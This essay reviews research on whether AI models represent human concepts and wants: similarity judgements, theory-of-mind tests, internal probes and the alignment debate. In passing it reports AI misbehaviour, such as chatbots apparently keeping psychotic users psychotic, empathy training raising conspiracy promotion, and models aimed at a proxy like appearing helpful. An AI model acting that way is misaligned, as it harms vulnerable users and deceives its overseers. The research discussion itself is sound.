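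The method assigns a single degree of similarity to any two things, although similarity depends on context. A cat resembles a fox more than a sofa, but it may resemble the sofa more when the question is what belongs in a house. Muttenthaler and colleagues list this neglect of context as a limitation, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) takes up the problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that representations may differ between individuals and cultures, so a model that matches the average person may not match any individual.

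### What language models get right about objects

Researchers can ask language models the same questions in words. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects from language models and from multimodal models, which also process images. The judgements cover less than half a per cent of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets of these objects, but they were enough to give each object a stable set of 66 numbers that predicted the models' choices.

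The objects formed clusters like those in human judgements, and people could interpret the 66 dimensions. The objects' values on these dimensions also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of objects share basic features with human ones but are not identical to them. According to a Xinhua news report (2025), the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's.

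An earlier comparison found a similar advantage for training on images. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, represented 4,442 words. The models were close to people on aspects such as emotion but further away on sensation and movement. GPT-4 was closer than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images. This gives some support to Kaj Sotala's worry that a machine without a body would form different concepts. However, the models are now old, and GPT-4 narrowed the gap without having a body.

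Both studies look at how models respond. But a model trained on a lot of text about how people classify things could respond as people do while organising its representations differently. So Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined the embeddings inside more than 40 language models. They used classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, including ratings of how typical each item is of its category (an orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash).

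They sorted each model's embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories and measured the overlap on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.45 for the embeddings of single words and about 0.55 for the best layer of each model. Size mattered little, since BERT-large, a small model by current standards, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. In one model they followed through training, most of the agreement appeared early.

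The models captured typicality less well. Shani and colleagues measured how close the embeddings of words such as "orange" and "squash" were to the embedding of their category, "fruit", and correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. A helper with such representations might know that oranges and squashes are both fruit but have little idea which to bring someone who asks for fruit. It might still answer correctly if asked in words, which the experiment doesn't test. The experiment also leaves out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their embeddings aren't public.

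Shani and colleagues' most striking claim is that language models compress meaning more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. If eight foods fall into two groups of four, naming the group narrows eight possibilities to four, which is one bit. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category, and β, which Shani and colleagues set to 1, determines how much distortion counts in the score. Lower scores are better, and the groups derived from the models' embeddings scored lower than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people keep richer, less compact concepts because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

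The comparison favours the models, however. Shani and colleagues formed the models' groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for groups with low distortion, and measured distortion in the embedding space. People didn't form categories such as "furniture" to be compact in that space, so we should expect human categories to score worse. The weak results on typicality are better evidence of a difference between models and people.

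### Whether models converge

Some researchers expect the gap to close as models improve. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever their design and training data. If the hypothesis is right, it would encourage those who, like John Wentworth, hope that different minds find the same abstractions.

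Researchers can test the hypothesis by comparing nearest neighbours. For each item, they list the items that each model places closest to it and count how many appear on both lists. Network A and the woman agree on the nearest neighbour of each of the four objects except the umbrella. Other measures, such as the rank correlation, compare all the similarities at once.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues showed that large models can get high similarity scores partly because of their size. To correct for this, they shuffled the items, so that one model's representation of a cat might be paired with another's representation of a teapot, and calculated how much similarity remained by chance. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, the correction largely removed the trend towards greater overall similarity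 in larger models. Larger models still had more neighbours in common, but the distances between those neighbours did not match across models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by shared neighbours. It adds that there is no consensus on what the models would be converging to.

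So there is good evidence for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which better models increasingly agree about which things are most similar. A value learner needs more than this, because many human values concern broad categories such as people, animals or living things. Models might agree about which animals are most like a lizard without agreeing that lizards belong with dogs rather than with leaves. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the largest gap between models and people in these broad categories.

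Models could also agree with one another but not with people. In the *Nature* study, models with different training objectives had quite different representations at first, which became much more alike after the researchers trained the models on human-like judgements. At least in this case, human data made the models converge, whereas the hypothesis is that the world itself does.

### Finding one concept inside a model

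A model may contain a concept that matches a human one, but its designers have to find it before a value learner can use it. Researchers look for concepts with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many patterns called features. A feature that responds only to the past tense, for example, looks like a concept that designers could read off or adjust.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with known concepts, including tense, grammatical voice and whether a text is positive or negative. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When the researchers changed the strength of one feature to steer the model, they often affected several concepts, even though the features barely interacted.

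A feature can therefore reliably indicate a concept without being a good way to change it. A designer who strengthened a feature that responds to "dry", hoping to make a machine value dryness, might also change how it treats other things. Lang and Forré's suggestion of building a set of human features from a large model's internal representations would have to deal with this problem. Their method mostly needs to read concepts, which seems easier than changing them. But tense and voice are simple, clearly defined concepts, and honesty and well-being are unlikely to be easier to isolate.

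### Learning ten kinds of value

None of this shows that a closer match helps a machine learn what people value. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023; presented at NeurIPS 2024) tests this most directly. It gives the example of a robot that steals candy and gets a mild penalty from its owner. She wants it to learn from this to avoid other harmful acts too, without having to try each one. Whether it does depends on which acts it represents as similar to stealing candy.

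They start with a machine that predicts a person's score for a new action from her scores for known ones, giving more weight to similar actions. In the simplest case there are two known actions with scores y₁ and y₂, and the new action is equally similar to both. The prediction is then

score = c_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c_known)

where c_new is the similarity between the new action and each known one, and c_known is the similarity between the two known ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman scores stealing a quarter at −2 and leaving a taxi without paying at −3. The machine has to predict her score for awarding a prize to someone who stole the winning design:

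| Machine's similarities | c_new | c_known | Predicted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as hers | 0.50 | 0.25 | −2.0 |
| Wrong about the new action | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.4 |
| Wrong about the known actions | 0.50 | 0.65 | −1.5 |

The machine is off by 0.4 in both of the lower rows, but the error does more harm when it concerns the new action. Under simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues derive this result in general and also predict that errors grow steadily as the match gets worse. They measure error against what a machine with the woman's own similarities would predict, not against her real opinion, so the theory leaves open whether her similarities are a good guide to her values.

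They tested the predictions with a multi-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward. The first version was purely simulated. The researchers derived the agent's similarities from the same scores it was trying to learn, then corrupted them by varying amounts. Agents with less corrupted similarities earned more reward and took fewer immoral actions. With heavy corruption, an agent would have done better to ignore similarity. This version confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about people, because the uncorrupted similarities already contained the answer.

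The version with human data used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 scored the actions from 0 to 100 on ten aspects of value, with 20 people per aspect. Twenty language models provided alternative sets of similarities, whose correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

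In the first phase, which Wynn and colleagues call personalisation, an agent could use 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps it picked one from a random selection and received the average human score for it, plus some noise. An action counted as bad if its score was below 50. In the generalisation phase the agent faced the other 25 actions and learned nothing more. The agent's similarities stayed fixed throughout. Over 100 runs per model, the closeness of the match with people had these correlations with the agent's results:

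| Aspect of value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
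| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

For nine of the ten, a closer match went with better results on new actions. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because what people find hard depends on their own abilities. As the theory predicted, similarities between old and new actions mattered most. For morality, the match on those similarities alone had a correlation of 0.77 with reward on new actions, compared with 0.50 for the match on similarities among the old actions.

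The evidence for safer exploration is more mixed. While learning about morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, agents with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that these were mostly actions just below the cutoff of 50, and that the same agents took far fewer severely bad ones. This defence is reasonable because a machine that tells small lies while learning is safer than one that occasionally does something terrible. It also shows how much the count of bad actions depends on the cutoff.

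The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because a correlation of 0.13 across twenty models could easily be due to chance, yet Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all of these results. Their calculation presumably treated repeated runs of each model as independent, although they all used the same similarities. The models also differ in many other ways, so some other feature of better models might explain both why they match people and why they help the agent. A follow-up experiment partly addresses this concern by blending each model's similarities with people's, and the agents improved as the human share grew.

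They also ran a control in which the reward was the number of characters in a description. On this task, an agent with length-based similarities earned more reward than one with human similarities (80 against 70). When the two agents learned about morality instead, the one with human similarities took 38 bad actions in 1,000 steps and the other took 594. So human similarities aren't better for every task.

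They aren't always enough for learning values, either. Even when the agent used people's own similarities, and so matched them perfectly, it took 410 bad actions in 1,000 steps when applying what it had learned about compassion to new actions, compared with 18 for morality. This may be partly because few of the available actions were compassionate.

The results also come from simple agents that had only similarities and scores to learn from. When Wynn and colleagues gave the morality task directly to nine large language models, most took fewer than one bad action on average, and the correlation between matching people's similarities and earning reward fell to 0.1. These models had presumably learned about morality in training, so the task was too easy to show whether human-like representations had helped them.

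Wynn and colleagues build on Sucholutsky and Griffiths's 2023 work on image classification. In that work, models with human-like representations tended to learn better from a few examples and to cope better with unfamiliar or deliberately misleading pictures. Models very unlike people could also learn well from few examples, so a close match seems to be one of several routes to efficient learning. Any route will do for ordinary image classification, but this is less clear for values, where the right answer depends on what people think.

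### From scores to behaviour

Wynn and colleagues point out that their task is not inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Their agent is given a score for how good each action was, whereas an IRL observer has to infer it, so the experiment doesn't test any of the ways that inference can go wrong. In a bandit task, choices also have no effect on later ones, so the agent can't learn that people value some actions as means to something else.

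The descriptions contribute even more to the result. A sentence about stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper already identifies the person, the coin and its owner, and classifies the event as theft. The experiment therefore supports a narrow claim. If an observer has somehow learned what people think of some situations, and describes those situations in human terms, then judging similarity as people do will probably help it predict what they think of others. Even this claim needs wider testing, because the 50 actions all came from one category of a single dataset and the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States.

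Research on robots comes closer to observed behaviour. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and a woman pushes it away from her laptop. If the robot's only features for describing the task are the tilt of the cup and the length of the path, it can't represent her reason and may conclude that she likes long paths. In a method that Andreea Bobu and colleagues published in 2021, the robot detects that none of its features explains the push and asks her to teach it a new one. She guides the arm from above the laptop to well away from it, and the robot learns a feature whose value falls steadily along the way. It then uses her corrections to estimate how much she cares about this feature.

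A later method by Bobu and colleagues (2023) applies the odd-one-out question to behaviour by asking people which two of three movements are most alike. Two movements that both keep the cup away from the laptop should count as similar even if the arm bends differently, so the robot can learn from the answers what matters to a person before it learns whether she wants more or less of it. In simulations and with real users, the learned representations were far from perfect but generalised better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

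These methods separate learning what a person pays attention to from learning what she wants, and both parts use real movements instead of sentences. But they need a person who is present and willing to answer questions. The robot also starts with a lot of help, because its designers have told it where the arm, cup and laptop are.

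## What language models know of humans and their wants

The sentence "she took her umbrella because it looked like rain" supplies the three things missing from the film of the hallway. It picks out the woman, explains her movement by a belief and a want, and names the rain and the umbrella in words she might use herself. People constantly explain one another's behaviour in terms of wants, so they write many sentences like this. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, learns from a very large number of them.

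In 2019 Charlie Steiner wanted a machine to learn from descriptions like these. He doubted that rewarding it for predicting people accurately and efficiently would be enough, since the psychology people use has changed over history and so can't be the only efficient one. He also planned to examine whether anyone could solve AI safety by asking GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced that year, "What does the human want?"

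OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to continue text, so it would have answered with whatever was likely to follow that question on a web page. At best this would be the opinion of an average internet user. Developers now also train models to follow instructions and answer questions (instruction tuning), and the answers are far better. But a model's evidence about humans is still mostly people's descriptions of each other.

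These descriptions contain the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann proved can't come from behaviour alone. A colleague who writes that a man missed his deadline because he underestimated the work separates what he wanted from how badly he planned. If she is wrong, and he was avoiding a project he hated, the model learns her mistake too.

### False beliefs and transparent bags

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. Psychologists often test for it with a false-belief task. In one well-known version, Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. A child who understands that Maxi can be wrong expects him to look in the blue cupboard.

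Early tests of whether language models can track false beliefs gave conflicting results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Michal Kosinski, who had a research assistant unaware of the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks. In one original task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the older GPT-3.5 still said she believed it held chocolate, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go.

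Those models are now well out of date. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the most capable current models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, though small changes to a test's format can still lower their performance.

A larger study of weaker models shows more clearly what text by itself can teach. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 short passages to 41 models whose internal workings are public. In each passage a character, say John, puts an object in one place, and someone else moves it, either in front of him or while he is out. The passage ends just before the last word, as in "John thinks the book is in the". Trott and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two places:

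log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

The log odds should be positive if John left the book in the box and didn't see it go into the basket, and negative if he watched.

Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether John had seen the move. The best were right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average was 56.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The 613 people who had completed the same passages in an earlier study were right 82.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These figures are a poor guide to the most capable current models, which are probably much larger and can reason at length before they answer. The models tested had to complete the sentence at once.

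The study also found that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the passage ends with "John thinks" than when it ends with "John looks in". Some models showed this bias more strongly than people and others less, so the patterns of language could be enough to explain it in people. No model came close to people's sensitivity to what John had seen, which suggests that people get at least part of that sensitivity from something other than the statistics of words.

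### Guessing what someone is trying to do

Unlike a reader of stories, an observer of real behaviour has to work out who did what from pictures and sound. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can do this, using recordings from 348 people who acted out scripts while wearing camera glasses. In one script, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin while a different item lies in front of them. The model should infer that the wearer wants a search on whether the second item is recyclable. Besides the video, the model receives a transcript of the sound, the invented contents of apps such as a calendar, and descriptions of the wearer's earlier recordings.

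The best model picked the correct goal from four options 84 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for people. Without a list, the models produced a relevant goal only 55 per cent of the time. The second figure matters more for value learning, because an observer won't be given a short list of possible wants that includes the correct one. The researchers tested people on recordings that annotators had interpreted in much the same way, which helped their score. GPT-4.1, the best-known of the models, is more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

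The test leaves out two of the observer's harder problems. The model doesn't have to identify the human, who is taken to be whoever is wearing the glasses, as in the interface method. The goals are also all things a phone could do, such as setting a timer or adding to a shopping list, so a model could do well without any idea of why the wearer wants to recycle.

Other researchers use a language model to supply the concepts and Bayes' theorem to weigh the evidence. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, have the model propose hypotheses about what someone wants, then estimate how probable each of that person's actions would be under each hypothesis. A short program multiplies these probabilities. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) likewise uses a language model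 to estimate how probable an action is, given a goal and a belief.

In the main example of Gelpí and colleagues, a woman starts in a room where she can see that a Chinese restaurant is open. She walks on through two more rooms, and from the last one she can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed. She then goes back and eats at the Chinese one. With three equally likely hypotheses and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

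| Hypothesis | Leaves the Chinese restaurant | Walks on to the last room | Goes back to eat Chinese | All three | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| likes Japanese best, then Chinese | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.729 | 85% |
| likes Chinese best | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.002 | under 1% |
| doesn't mind | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 15% |

If the Japanese restaurant had been open, someone who liked it best would have been very unlikely to turn back. Changing that one figure in the first row from 0.90 to 0.05 makes "doesn't mind" the most likely explanation, at about 75 per cent.

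When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the combined method, using twenty hypotheses and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model, assigned a probability of 48.4 per cent to the correct order of preferences (Japanese, Chinese, Mexican). GPT-4o assigned it 1.2 per cent when asked for the probabilities directly. Two other ways of prompting the model to reason step by step made it more confident that she preferred Chinese food, because that was what she ate.

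The improvement was uneven on a harder set of questions, about a person looking for things in an apartment. These are the percentages of correct answers about the person's goal:

| | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with inverse planning | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 34.0 | 67.5 | 74.0 |
| The person has just updated a belief | 2.7 | 80.4 | 65.0 |
| The person holds a false belief | 42.7 | 46.6 | 76.7 |

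The method hardly helped when the person was mistaken about something. Alice is mistaken about the bakery, so an observer built like this could still misjudge her.

Rane and colleagues wrote the two possible construals in the experiment with Alice by hand, a limitation that a language model removes. In a less restricted test by Gelpí and colleagues, the language model generated the hypotheses itself. A woman planning a surprise party watches what her colleague eats on four occasions. On three of them, illness or a lack of choice keeps the colleague from the food she likes, and on the fourth she picks Thai. The combined method assigned a probability of 37 per cent to the colleague's real tastes, Thai and Indian food. The language model alone assigned them 5 per cent and gave 62 per cent to plain or comforting food.

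Such a method can only find explanations that the language model generates, and Gelpí and colleagues warn that some of these may be stereotypes. The separate calculation helped some smaller models a good deal, but GPT-4o did equally well when it worked out the final probabilities itself, if it went through the hypotheses one at a time. It is therefore unclear how long the separate calculation will be needed.

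### Beliefs inside the network

A model could answer all these questions correctly without keeping any record of what a character believes. To check for such a record, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a particular fact from a network's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Zhu and colleagues (2024) on two small models with seven billion parameters each. Their probes could detect what the main character believed and, separately, what was true in the story. For Maxi's story, that would mean one record of his belief that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard and another of its real location in the green one. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for a model that processes video.

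A probe shows only that the information is present in the model. An experiment can test whether the model uses it, and Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ran one in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave models a story in which Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. They then copied in a small part of the model's internal activity from a run on a similar story with different colours, and left everything else unchanged.

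Copying one part changed the colour in the answer almost equally well whether the question was about Anna's belief or the real cup, so this part stores a colour without marking it as believed or true. A different part, active where the question is asked, determines which of the two colours the model reports. Copying that part switched the answer from the colour Anna believed to the real one, or the reverse, without bringing in a colour from the other story. Steele and colleagues found this arrangement in models from three developers.

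The researchers also compared beliefs the story states with beliefs the model has to work out from what Anna saw. The model used largely the same store for both. When they changed whom a character had seen painting the cup, the belief the model worked out changed in 99 per cent of cases. This is better evidence than a test score, because it shows that the answer depends on what the character could see. It also means that an engineer who found the store and read "blue" in it wouldn't know whether the cup was blue or Anna just thought so.

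These experiments cover only colours in very short stories. They don't test whether the models can use Anna's belief to predict what she will do, and they include nothing about what she wants.

### Whose idea of a person

"Human" in these comparisons usually means the people who took the test, and the text that models learn from doesn't represent everyone equally either. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that the responses of the language models of the time were most like those of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance fell as a population's cultural distance from these societies grew, with a correlation of −0.70.

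This could lead an observer to misread behaviour. In some places, a polite guest refuses food twice before accepting it. A model that expects people to say what they want would take the first refusal at face value and stop offering food to a guest who wants it. The model may have learned about the custom from text, but it also has to recognise when a guest is following it.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kearney and colleagues from the same year, which found that the values expressed by Anthropic's model Claude differed considerably with the language of the prompt. This might be a sensible adjustment to the person asking, but it might also mean that a bilingual woman gets help with different priorities depending on which language she uses. The result concerns the values the model expresses, so it is only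 indirect evidence of what the model has learned about what people want.

### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

Someone who shares a first short story with a chatbot may want criticism or may just want the chatbot to notice that they finished it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used this contrast to test whether a model that has inferred what a person wants also acts on it. Each test message ended with the same words, such as a statement that the birdhouse is done and works now. The sentence before those words showed whether the sender was proud of the work or wanted to hear about its flaws.

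In all six of the small models Kwon examined, a probe could identify which of the two the sender wanted. It succeeded even on phrasings that were not in its training data, where a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. When the sender only implied the want, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, the probe was right 87 to 95 per cent of the time. Kwon also checked two of the models as they were before instruction tuning, and the information was already present in them.

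Without any intervention, three of the models respected the wish for simple recognition only 57 to 65 per cent of the time and otherwise offered feedback that nobody had asked for. The other three respected it 82 to 93 per cent of the time. When Kwon added a particular pattern to the internal activity of the first three, their figures rose to between 85 and 98 per cent. In the model that Kwon studied most closely, a plain instruction worked about as well.

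This is the most direct evidence here about wants, as opposed to beliefs, but it comes from a preprint by one independent researcher and covers only one kind of want in depth. Kwon scored most replies by looking for typical phrases that offer feedback, though three human raters largely agreed with the scores on a sample of 60. Kwon also had to search for a pattern that worked, because the most obvious candidate, the average difference between the two kinds of message at the point where the probe worked best, tended to make the problem worse. Even the pattern that worked could, at full strength, make the model withhold feedback from someone who had explicitly asked for it. Mueller and colleagues, who studied simpler concepts, also found them easier to read inside a model than to change cleanly.

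There is also a gap between what models report about themselves and what they do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed earlier findings that a language model shows consistent preferences when asked to choose between many pairs of outcomes. These include preferences its developers never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. But when models were promised an outcome they had ranked highly in return for good work, they did no better than when promised an outcome they disliked, or nothing at all. The models may not have treated the promises as real. Even so, a model's choices in a questionnaire are poor evidence of what it will do elsewhere, and this presumably applies to its answers about human values too.

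### Is the concept enough?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had removed one of the main reasons for expecting alignment to be hard. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he recalls that researchers at MIRI often described identifying human values as a difficult problem, mainly because those values are so complex. Nate Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett claims that GPT-4 was already fairly good at it. If so, designers no longer have to write down what makes an outcome good, because they can describe the outcome to a model and ask whether it is good.

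The argument is strongest for everyday cases. Barnett notes that people in early discussions also worried about edge instantiation, the tendency of a powerful optimiser to satisfy a goal with an extreme outcome that nobody had in mind. A model that gives sensible answers about lost wallets and sick relatives might still rate such an outcome as good, particularly if another machine has searched for one that the model will rate that way.

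Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI, don't think the models' grasp of language is a large part of the solution. They think it helps only if someone has a way to use it to make an AI pursue the right things. *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but adds that "this doesn't help much". It compares this to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typing errors, which makes success enormously more likely but leaves the task hopeless.

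The reason given is that an AI's behaviour comes from a tangle of internal processes, in which human concepts may get mixed up in odd ways. The AI doesn't learn a set of words and then steer towards the ones people like best, in the sense they intend. The page's example is that chatbots seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. This is a good example of a machine acting against a person's interests despite being trained on a great deal of text about mental health. The comparison with monkeys is less convincing, because it assumes that training produces the intended result about as rarely as random typing does, which optimists deny.

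John Wentworth makes a narrower objection. Even if a model contains an accurate concept of human values, it also contains countless other concepts, and designers still have to connect its goals to the right one. If they train it on instructions or ratings, they may connect its goals to a proxy, such as appearing to help. Wentworth accepts that training on a proxy might by luck produce a machine that aims at human values, but thinks nobody could check whether it had. An optimist can reply that the proxy only needs to be good enough that the machine does useful work and lets people correct it, and people can then improve the proxy as machines become more capable. Kwon's experiment partly supports both sides. It shows that it is possible to find a want inside a model and make the model act on it, but the obvious way of doing this failed, and the way that worked went too far.

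The concept itself may also be faulty. *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a 2023 essay, considers what a model learns about trees by predicting people. People have some procedure for deciding whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake will pass it. To predict what people will call a tree, a model should learn this procedure, including its weaknesses. Learning which things really are trees would help it much less. A machine that used the learned concept as a goal could therefore accept papier-mâché trees, just as the human simulator in the vault example would accept a picture of the diamond.

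People mean more by "tree" than whatever they currently take to be a tree, since they would accept correction from a biology textbook. One could define the real concept as the one people would reach after all such corrections, but the essay points out that the corrections might never converge, might converge on the wrong concept, or might take far too long. Asking the model in plain English for things that are "actually" trees doesn't solve the problem, because the model also has to interpret "actually".

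A commenter suggested that a model which acts in the world and gets feedback from a person would have to learn what the person's words really refer to. The author replied that the same fake tree would fool the person giving the feedback. Another commenter asked whether the ordinary, fallible concept might be good enough for a machine of roughly human ability that helps people build a safer successor. The author found this plausible, and said the argument was about machines far more capable than people. The argument also leaves room for Wentworth's natural abstractions. If "tree" is one of them, that category might be easier for the model to use than a separate one for human opinion.

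The problem is probably worse for wants than for trees, because there is no textbook to correct mistakes about what someone wants. If a woman's friends all think she enjoys organising parties, they will write as though she does, and a model that learns from what they write will predict their next remark correctly even if they are wrong. Her own messages may contradict theirs, but people are sometimes wrong about their own wants too.

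### How training on one value affects others

The tangle Yudkowsky and Soares describe can be partly measured. Developers can train a model to act on one value and check what happens to its others. This matters because the side effects can be unpleasant. For example, Liu and colleagues cite research in which models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

They took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's choices. They then trained separate copies of four open models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using two standard methods. One method trained the model on examples of good replies, and the other rewarded it for preferring the better of two replies. They then tested each copy in thousands of situations where two values conflicted.

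For a value v₂, let a be the average score, from 0 to 1, that a model gets for supporting v₂ before training on some value v₁, and a′ its score afterwards. The effect of v₁ on v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a model scores 0.60 for respecting users' choices. If training it to give honest feedback raises this to 0.80, the model has closed half of the remaining gap to 1, and G is 0.5. If the score instead drops to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its original score, and G is −0.25. Doing this for every pair gives a table with 49 rows and 66 columns.

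Training generally worked. Its average effect on the value being trained ranged from 0.26 to 0.42 across the eight combinations of model and method. Its effects on other values were smaller but followed a similar pattern across the combinations, with an average correlation of 0.76. Liu and colleagues then tried to predict this pattern before training. They used several measures of similarity between values and checked whether training on one value had more effect on the values most similar to it.

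Similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. A better method was to have the model write replies supporting a value and replies opposing it, and record how its internal activity differed between the two. The best methods using internal activity reached 0.45. No measure of similarity could get much beyond 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions while the effects of training can differ. For example, teaching a model honesty may affect its tact more than teaching it tact affects its honesty.

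So how people define two values is a very poor guide to whether a model will learn them together. This doesn't show that the model misunderstands the definitions, because Liu and colleagues used a separate, much smaller language model to compare them, and the low figure may partly reflect what that model misses. The same small model made better predictions when they gave it examples of replies instead of definitions.

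In a further test, one model was trained separately on 64 different sets of six values. Each resulting model was then asked to continue a conversation containing a reply that violated its values, presented as its own. Models were more likely to return to their values when those values had similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). A developer could use this to choose values that support one another, although the most compatible set isn't necessarily the one people most want.

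The side effects of training are regular enough to be partly predictable, and they are similar across models from two developers. This is evidence against the idea that training produces only a tangle, at least in models with up to about 32 billion parameters. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The similarity between models may also be partly due to the researchers training them on the same data and using one language model, Qwen, to write the test situations and score the answers. The 66 values are rules of conduct for an assistant, such as avoiding padding and not moralising, so a model could follow all of them and still be wrong about what its user wants.

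## Whether concepts can be learned before values

Rane and colleagues hold that people and machines must share concepts before anyone can attempt to align values. This could mean that a person's values are undefined for an observer that lacks that person's concepts, that the observer will infer the wrong values, or only that it will need more data to find the right ones.

Charlie Steiner's and John Wentworth's arguments support the claim that the values would be undefined. If a woman's utility function depends on the moods of ghosts, an observer whose model has nothing corresponding to a ghost can't state what she wants. This is hard to dispute, but it only means that the observer must have her concepts by the time it describes her values. It could learn both from the same evidence, as an archaeologist may work out what an unfamiliar tool is while working out what its owner was trying to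 do.

The case of Alice and the bakery supports the claim that the inference goes wrong. But the observer that correctly inferred her preference did so by inferring her beliefs and tastes in one calculation, so the experiment doesn't show that either has to be inferred first.

The evidence that shared concepts reduce the data an observer needs comes mainly from Wynn and colleagues, whose agents usually handled new actions better if they judged similarity as people do. An observer without this advantage might make up for it with more data.

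None of this shows that concepts have to come first. It is also disputed whether they can.

### Stretching a concept to a new case

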